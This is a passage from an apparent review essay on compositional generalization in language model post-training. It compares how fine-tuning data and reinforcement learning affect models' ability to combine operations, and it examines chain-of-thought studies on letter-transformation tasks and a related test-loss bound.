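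*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion. Its models saw three pairs of coloured grids and had to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Qwen3-8B couldn't do this at all before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on single operations only, it found no correct two-operation program for any of 500 tasks, even with 512 attempts at each, and after reinforcement learning it still solved 1% or less. When the fine-tuning data included 100 two-operation programs, the model solved 20.4% of the tasks within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then added 2.1 percentage points, but this gain disappeared with 512 attempts.

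The models' different starting points may explain much of this disagreement. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's better answers, so it has nothing to strengthen if all of them are wrong. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs given enough attempts, and each prompt stated which functions to apply and in what order. Ma and Anand's model had to work out which of 119 operations to use, and in the main experiments it had to write the program without reasoning first.

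*Select and Improve* (2026) supports this explanation. When the fine-tuning data contained chains of two arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the data contained no chains, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. Reinforcement learning can apparently turn occasional successes into a general method, but only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

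How far the method extends may also depend on the structure of the solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents solutions to Countdown puzzles as trees. Models trained by reinforcement learning could produce tree shapes that hadn't occurred in training, but they learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided trees.

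### Composed examples without shortcuts

A training example teaches composition only if the model can't solve it more simply. For instance, mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally gives the same result as a single 180-degree rotation. Ma and Anand call such programs reducible. After fine-tuning on 100 of them, the model solved at most about 1% of the two-operation tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 18.3% after fine-tuning on programs that had no one-operation equivalent.

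The examples in the prompt also had to rule out simpler answers. If all three grids are symmetrical, mirroring them changes nothing, so the examples fit "recolour" as well as "mirror and recolour". When Ma and Anand kept the irreducible programs but stopped choosing grids to exclude such coincidences, the figure fell to 6.9%.

Ma and Anand found a smaller effect on HotpotQA, a set of "multi-hop" questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia passages. Some of its questions can be answered from one passage. On questions that do need both, a model fine-tuned on 500 questions of the same kind reached an F1 score of 79.1, compared with 75.2 after training on HotpotQA questions that need only one passage and 73.3 after training on ordinary single-passage questions. Multi-hop questions that could be answered from one passage were thus only slightly better training data than ordinary ones.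 However, Ma and Anand sorted the questions by matching words, so some may be in the wrong group.

### When written steps only repeat the training data

Models can copy their written steps from familiar combinations. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

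After training on three of the four possible ordered pairs of operations, the models wrote the correct intermediate string for the fourth pair every time but gave the right answer in only 0.01% of cases. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models following the most similar pair from training. For example, a model asked to replace the letters twice would replace them once and then move a letter. Models trained on only one order of the two operations wrote the steps in that order even when the prompt asked for the reverse. All their answers were still correct because these two operations give the same result in either order, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model followed the steps in the question.

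Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought works only near the training distribution, and they support this with a limit on the test loss:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss, Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. For a held-out combination, training and test have no example in common, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. No loss can exceed B, so the formula allows any result from perfect accuracy to complete failure, and the evidence for their conclusion comes from the experiments.

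The training data in those experiments had very little variety. If every training example uses the same two operations in the same order, a model can answer correctly without using the instruction. In the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues with six letter-replacing functions, described earlier, the small networks that wrote out each step were almost perfect on new sequences. Zhao and colleagues found that their models learned an unseen pair quickly when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A lack of variety in training therefore explains these failures better than a general inability to reason in steps.

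The same pattern appeared when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their task, so size alone doesn't protect a model from narrow fine-tuning. But the leading models of 2026 learn from a far wider range of problems and can reason at much greater length. They have proved long-open conjectures by reasoning this way, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). A model that could only repeat sequences of steps from its training data could not have found such proofs. The same model may still fail to combine two obscure facts correctly when it has to answer at once, because it can't write down the bridge entity or correct a wrong step.
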